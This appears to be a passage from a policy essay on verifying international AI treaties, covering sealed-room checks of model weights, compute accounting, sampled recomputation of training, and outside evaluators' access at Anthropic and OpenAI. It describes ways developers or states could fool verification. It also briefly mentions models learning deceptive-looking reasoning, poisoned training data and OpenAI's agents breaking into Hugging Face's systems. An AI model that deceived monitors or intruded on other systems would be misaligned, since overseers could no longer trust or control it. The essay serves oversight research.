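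These results are encouraging for a customer who suspects that a company is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, but a treaty inspector faces a harder opponent. The formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model whose behaviour differs substantially. The test could miss a small change that a government made to affect only the model's answers on one military subject. The forgeries that failed were also natural ones to try, and a State could devise better ones.

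The proofs also reveal some of the model's weights, which is a serious problem. In a network with 30 layers and 4,000 inputs to every unit, each path would expose 120,000 weights. Copying all seven billion would take at least 58,000 paths, which an inspectorate checking 1,000 a day would receive within two months. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to hide the weights and expect that the proofs would still be much faster than earlier ones. Another option is to check the proofs inside the sealed room, so that the exposed weights stay there. The checking computer could be far smaller than one that repeats every answer in full.

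A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about it. In practice, the surrounding system reveals a little more. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, lists what an observer can still learn, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, an upper limit on the model's size, the timing of responses, and when the developer updates the model. Customers of such services can already see most of this. A list like this is more useful to a developer than a general promise of secrecy, because the developer can decide which disclosures to accept.

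### Trusting the checking computer

The main objection to this approach is that both sides have to trust the computer in the sealed room. The developer fears that it will keep or transmit the weights, and the inspectors fear that it will display "pass" whatever the developer has done. Misplaced trust in an ordinary measuring instrument might expose one recipe, but this computer holds the developer's entire product.

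It helps to separate the developer's fear of leaks from the inspectors' fear of tampering. The developer can control the walls, the power supply and the single wire that carries the result, and can keep the machine when it wears out. The inspectors can control what is inside the machine. But each side will want to be the last to examine it. A developer who opens the case to look for a hidden transmitter could also alter the circuits.

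One way around this is for the inspectors to bring ten identical machines and the developer to pick one at random for the sealed room and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had rigged all ten, they would probably be caught, and if they had rigged one, it would have only a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the room. This works only if the developer's engineers can recognise a rigged chip, and Baker and colleagues list matching a finished chip to its published design as an open research problem. Alternatively, each side could run its own computer in the room and release a result only if the two computers' results matched. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips to compute correctly, but the developer would still have to be sure that nothing else got out of the inspectors' machine.

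Harack replies that code makes a better inspector than a person. Both sides can read a program in full before it runs, and programmers can write it so that it keeps nothing, whereas an inspector who has seen a flow diagram can't be made to forget it. He cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined with the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. It relied on confidential computing, in which a chip processes data while keeping it sealed even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

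That leaves the hard case, since the draft agreement is mainly between those two countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching tamper-proof security processors to AI chips, and requires the devices to be fully open source, auditable, and able to resist tampering by a State. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip-based and device-based checks until there is substantial progress on the open problems.

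People in the industry also seem to regard the technology as unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what most needed work. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but neither item is the company's main business.

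Even a trustworthy machine could reveal more than its makers intended. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of narrow reports can reveal the pattern of a laboratory's work, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected side also has to consider what better software might extract from the same reports in ten years. Daley suggests testing whether each channel leaks information when questioned repeatedly, and giving the owner evidence of what inspectors collected and kept. For the sealed room, the simplest precaution may be to run the same number of checks every day, however busy the data centre is.

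Daley also points out that cryptography cannot settle who should judge ambiguous evidence. Suppose the computer reports one "fail" in 300 checks. A technician may have recorded the wrong batch size, or the developer may have run a banned model. As with a disputed match at the ink plant, the developer could reveal only the item in question, showing a jointly chosen panel the failed question, its settings and the two different answers while the weights stayed in the room. Customers' questions can be private, so the agreement would have to allow this disclosure before the first failure.

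## Which schemes fit training code and training data

A sealed room suits model weights because nobody can remember a trillion numbers. But the most valuable parts of a training recipe can be short enough to remember. Suppose a developer has discovered that its models learn mathematics much faster if one kind of exercise comes at the end of training instead of the beginning. An inspector who hears this can use it at another company years later without copying any files.

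### Secrets that leave with the inspector

Keeping the code on site protects most of it. The software behind a large training run includes a lot of unglamorous engineering, such as the routines that keep thousands of chips synchronized, and a rival would need the files to benefit from it. But a discovery may take up only a few lines, and anyone competent to check training code can probably recognize them. Chemical firms face less of this risk because their inspectors are seldom experts in the product being made, such as ink.

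AI inspectors would also get better job offers than nuclear and chemical inspectors do. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million. The paper gives no source for these figures, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were quite inaccurate. Arms control bodies usually recruit from fields with few private employers, whereas AI companies would want to hire the inspectors.

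The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives expertise away. They count about 100 OPCW inspectors. An AI inspectorate of the same size with the same limit would lose at least 14 people in an average year, and the companies they had inspected would be among the most likely to hire them.

A new inspectorate could drop the limit and offer whole careers, and it could pay people who leave to stay out of the industry for a while. By the same comparison, AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a method that an inspector saw two years ago has probably lost much of its value. If 14 people left each year and each received $130,000 a year for two years, the payments would total about $3.6 million a year, which is small compared with the value of one good training method. Finding experts willing to accept this restriction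 would be harder than funding the payments.

A lifelong secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would help less, because a court would have to decide whether a former inspector had remembered an idea or his new colleagues had worked it out themselves.

The need-to-know rule matters more for training code than the grade does. Almost all current training code would belong in the OPCW's highest grade, so the grade would do little to distinguish one piece of code from another, but code is safer when fewer people can read it. Grades also last indefinitely by default, which suits an ink recipe better than a training method, because competitors may rediscover the method within a couple of years.

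### Computing power in, model out

If an agreement only limits how much computing goes into a model, inspectors have no reason to read the code. The American list of protected subjects would rightly exclude it from inspection as research data. Inspectors could instead treat the training run as an accounting area, like the one around the fuel factory's furnace. They would record the chips and hours that go in and take a hash of the model that comes out, and everything in between would stay private.

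Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, work on a run for ten days. Together they can do at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations, which is under the limit of 10^24 in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors can be sure of this without knowing what the chips did.

A developer could cheat by starting from a model it had already trained elsewhere, much as the owner of an enrichment plant could feed in unrecorded uranium. Inspectors would therefore also need a hash of the starting weights. A new model normally starts from random numbers, which the inspectors could supply. If the developer starts from one of its older models, the records have to cover that model's training too.

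A rival could also learn from the account how efficient the recipe is by dividing the model's test scores by the computing power used, just as the furnace's losses show how well it bakes pellets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to regard such figures as secrets. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

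*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews this kind of accounting. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a banned training run. According to the review, this is getting harder because better methods produce a stronger model from the same computing power and developers are learning to spread one run over many sites.

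Inspectors could also classify a chip's work from outside, for example by measuring its power use. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could fool such measurements. They think a brief look at the code might help by showing inspectors what measurements to expect from a declared job, but it would expose the recipe.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising method that needs no code is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a trillion weights, a single exchange could take a terabyte, while an answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore allow 128 chips fast links with one another but only a slow link to everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing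 technology, plus physical access and monitoring. The method suits a data centre whose owner has agreed not to train large models there, but it doesn't help where training is allowed.

### When a rule makes the code relevant

An agreement might restrict how developers train their models as well as how much computing they use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A treaty might forbid developers to reward a model for how that reasoning reads, because the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the reward program takes the reasoning into account. The relevance test would entitle them to ask about this, and a list that protected research data would have to allow the disclosure, as the American list does when the Convention requires it.

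AI companies and the outside experts who assess their models have already had disputes like this. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

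The duty to ask for the minimum can reduce how much code the inspectors need to see. They need to know about only the reward program, which may be a few hundred lines, and they might not even have to read it. They could give the program pairs of transcripts with the same final answer but different reasoning, and see whether the two scores differ. If the scores always match, the program is probably ignoring the reasoning, and the inspectors have learned nothing about how it judges answers. A computer in a sealed room could run thousands of pairs and report only "same" or "different".

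A developer could cheat by writing a program that recognises the test pairs, or by presenting a clean program and training with another. The test therefore has to use ordinary transcripts from the training run, and inspectors need a way to confirm that the program they tested is the one that did the training.

Other rules would expose much more of the developer's confidential work. If a treaty banned "methods likely to produce deceptive models", an inspector could reasonably ask for any of the code, the notes on failed experiments and the engineers' opinions. Drafters who want companies to accept inspections have good reason to write rules that inspectors can check with a narrow test, although such a test may not cover the dangers they worry about.

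### What the data contain

Like weights, training data are bulky, so keeping them on site protects them well. Ten trillion words of text are roughly 60 terabytes, which would take about 17 hours to copy even at a gigabyte a second.

The mixture of training data is different because a few numbers can reveal it. A developer might train on 40% web pages, 25% computer code, 15% scientific papers, 10% books and 10% worked problems. A rival may have spent months looking for the right proportions, and an inspector could write them down in seconds.

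Grades fit training data better than they fit weights, because the items in a dataset differ so much in sensitivity. A public web page needs no grade, a licensed newspaper archive would need one, and a hospital's patient records would need a high one. The OPCW's criteria would cover the patient records, and its rule on combining facts would cover the dataset as a whole.

Neither the developer nor the inspectors represent the interests of the patient in those records. The ink plant's manager can ask his government for protection, but a patient may not know that her records are in the data. An agreement on AI could require software to remove names and addresses before inspectors see a record. If the inspectors were checking a rule against training on personal data, though, the software would remove the evidence, so a program should search the records for them and report a count.

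### Three hundred records

Inspectors can check a large collection by reading a small random part of it, just as they could check a model's recorded answers. The arithmetic is the same:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of records that break the rule)^(number read)*

If 1% of the records break a rule, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. In a dataset of a million records, a sample of 300 exposes 0.03% of the data, and the developer keeps the rest private.

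| Share of records that break the rule | Chance with 100 records | Chance with 300 | Chance with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Three hundred records work as well for a billion as for a million, so sampling exposes a smaller share of a larger collection.

Sampling suits rules about common things, such as unlicensed books. It would probably miss 100 recipes for nerve agents among a million harmless records. For rare and dangerous records, a program that searches every record in the sealed room and reports only matches would be better. This would have the same weaknesses as blinded analysis at the ink plant.

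A random sample also reveals the mixture. If 30 of the 300 records are books, the inspector can conclude that books make up roughly 7% to 13% of the data. That is too imprecise for a rival to copy the mixture exactly, but it could shorten the search for a good one, and a larger sample would give a narrower range. The developer could hide the proportions by dividing the data by source and letting inspectors draw 300 records from each, though they would still learn the sources' names. With ten sources, they would read 3,000 records and have a 95% chance of finding a violation in any source where 1% of records broke the rule.

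Nothing in the sample shows that the developer trained on these records. A cheat could keep an eleventh source that he never mentions.

### Repeating one update in a hundred

Recomputation can link the data, the code and the finished model. Training proceeds by updates, and a large run may have many thousands of them. In each update, the software takes a batch of data and slightly adjusts the weights:

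*new weights, new state = f(old weights, old state, batch)*

The state is the software's running record of how the weights have been changing, and f is the training method written as a program. An inspector who has everything on the right-hand side can run f again and check whether the result matches. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so published schemes repeat only a sample of it.

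Scher and Thiergart suggested doing this in a data centre secure enough that every party would trust it not to leak anything, which they called "a tall order". Most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. Two later systems show how part of this might be done.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, wanted scientists to be able to trust one another's claims about how they trained a model. Treaties were not their concern, but the design fits the problem fairly well:

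1. Before each update, a program running beside the training software records short fingerprints of the weights and the state, and hashes of the batch.
2. The training software performs the update, and the program records the new fingerprints.
3. The program calculates a random-looking number from the record so far. About one time in a hundred, the number calls for a check, and the program repeats the update and compares the results.
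4. The program signs each entry and links it to the one before, so that nobody can change or remove an entry later.

The developer must commit to each result before learning whether a check will follow. If he cheats on 300 updates, there is a 95% chance that at least one check catches him, by the same arithmetic as for the records. If he cheats on one update, he will usually go undetected.

The fingerprint combines the weights in a fixed way, which takes little enough compute to do at every update. Changing a few weights will almost certainly alter it. Someone who wanted to tamper with the weights without altering the fingerprint would have to change many of them at once, in a balanced pattern, and repeating the update is likely to expose that.

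Whoever checks the signed record never has to see the program f, because the record includes a hash of it and the checker needs to know only that the same f ran throughout. To check compliance with a ban on a training method, inspectors could therefore examine f once, under safeguards both sides had agreed on, and rely on the hash for the rest of the run. The proof also assumes that f is short, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared text in the code.

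Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. By checking 1% of updates, it almost always caught changes to the data at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They also tried to retrain a finished model to misbehave without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every change large enough to matter. The largest run, on two processors, took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. This overhead is modest, but a trillion-weight model is 500 times larger than the largest one tested and needs thousands of chips, which makes small differences between two runs of the same update more likely.

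The published design has a serious gap for a company that keeps its weights secret, because the checker needs the weights to apply the fingerprint to the finished model. A treaty version would have to run that step in the sealed room.

The hashes can also reveal what is in the training data. The program hashes every short stretch of text in a batch, so someone with a particular passage can test whether it was in the data. An author who suspects that a developer used her book could check this way. But anyone can hash a text they already have, so a hash keeps a text secret only from people who cannot guess what it is. Liu and Sharma's public website compares the hashes with those of known collections, then shows the name of each collection it finds and the percentage of text it identified. If a developer's secret is its mixture of public texts, the website could reveal much of it. In a treaty,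 the hashes would have to stay in the sealed room too, or use a secret key.

The system also depends on a disguised program on the developer's machines, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or alter. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a government would have the time and the specialists to reverse-engineer the program. Full cryptographic proofs would remove the need for this trust, but they are also too slow for training. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needed just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a trillion-weight model could take 28 hours.

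### Checking a block at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) describes a system that keeps the weights from the checker by rerunning one block of layers at a time in a sealed processor. The same system can check fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a finished model to a customer's own data. For this, the company also has to store the weights and state at intervals, and each block covers a few updates as well as a few layers.

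Recording all this slowed training by 11–28% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Storage may be a bigger obstacle. The larger model needed at least 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. That amount is manageable for fine-tuning, but the original training of a large model would require an enormous amount of storage.

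A customer can catch more tampering with training data by checking the blocks where the data enter the model. In one calculation, a company had replaced 10% of the training examples with malicious ones. Checking 20% of all blocks at random gave a 36% chance of catching it, while half as many checks, all on the blocks where the data enter, gave a 98% chance. Inspectors checking training data could do the same, provided they choose the blocks after the training run has ended. Otherwise, a cheating company could see which blocks they check and adjust.

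The method is weaker against tampering with a small part of the weights in a single update. If the company altered a tenth of the weights in one update, a customer who checked half the blocks would have only an even chance of noticing. The check also has to tolerate small rounding differences, but in fine-tuning tests, corrupting a model took far larger changes than these.

A customer knows what is in the data because he supplied it, but a treaty inspector does not. Combining the two kinds of sampling could help. The sealed computer could repeat a random update to confirm that the recorded batch produced the new weights, then test records from that batch against the rules. An undeclared eleventh source would then either appear in the batches, where the rules apply to it, or cause a repeated update not to produce the recorded weights. None of the published systems combines the two.

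### What outside evaluators may see

Treaty inspections of AI remain hypothetical, but two companies have begun to let outsiders look at their code and data. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The companies' terms are the best available evidence of what a developer will show outsiders.

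Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

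It is less clear what METR can see of the model's design. NDTV lists model architecture as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter report of the same announcement, describes these as subject to redaction and mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. If METR may read the design but not publish it, the arrangement resembles letting inspectors read papers only at the plant. If METR may not read it, the arrangement resembles managed access, in which sensitive items are covered.

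OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators will receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" and other resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is close to a need-to-know rule in which OpenAI decides who needs what.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
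|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Systems roughly equal to those of internal risk teams | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant training data and records, for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions of confidential information |
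| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | A report on released models only, with possible redactions of intellectual property |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had proposed broader access in October, saying evaluators should ideally have about as much access to a company's code as an employee has, including the training code.

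Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI also limits what evaluators can learn from its staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees on an approved list, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may publish what it learns from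 a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These limits make sense for protecting a recipe, because a short secret is easiest to leak in conversation. But they seriously hinder an outsider trying to find out what went wrong in a training run, since employees know which questions the outsider has failed to ask.

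A treaty inspector would have a stronger position than Apollo. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for "IP protection", so OpenAI can refuse to show a relevant document because it is valuable. Under the OPCW's rules, a State that withheld it would still have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Apollo does have one right similar to a treaty inspector's, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, much as the report on a challenge inspection must describe how much access the team received.

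The companies also choose their evaluators and may do other business with them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

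Companies that accept these visitors might still refuse inspectors from a foreign government. Anthropic has shown its systems to six people from an organisation it knew well and had worked with for a year. An international team would include strangers, some from countries where Anthropic's rivals are based, and the company might have little say in who came.

Even people with broad access can read only a limited amount. Three outside researchers had six days in all at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement, they wrote, was significantly worse than that of human researchers.
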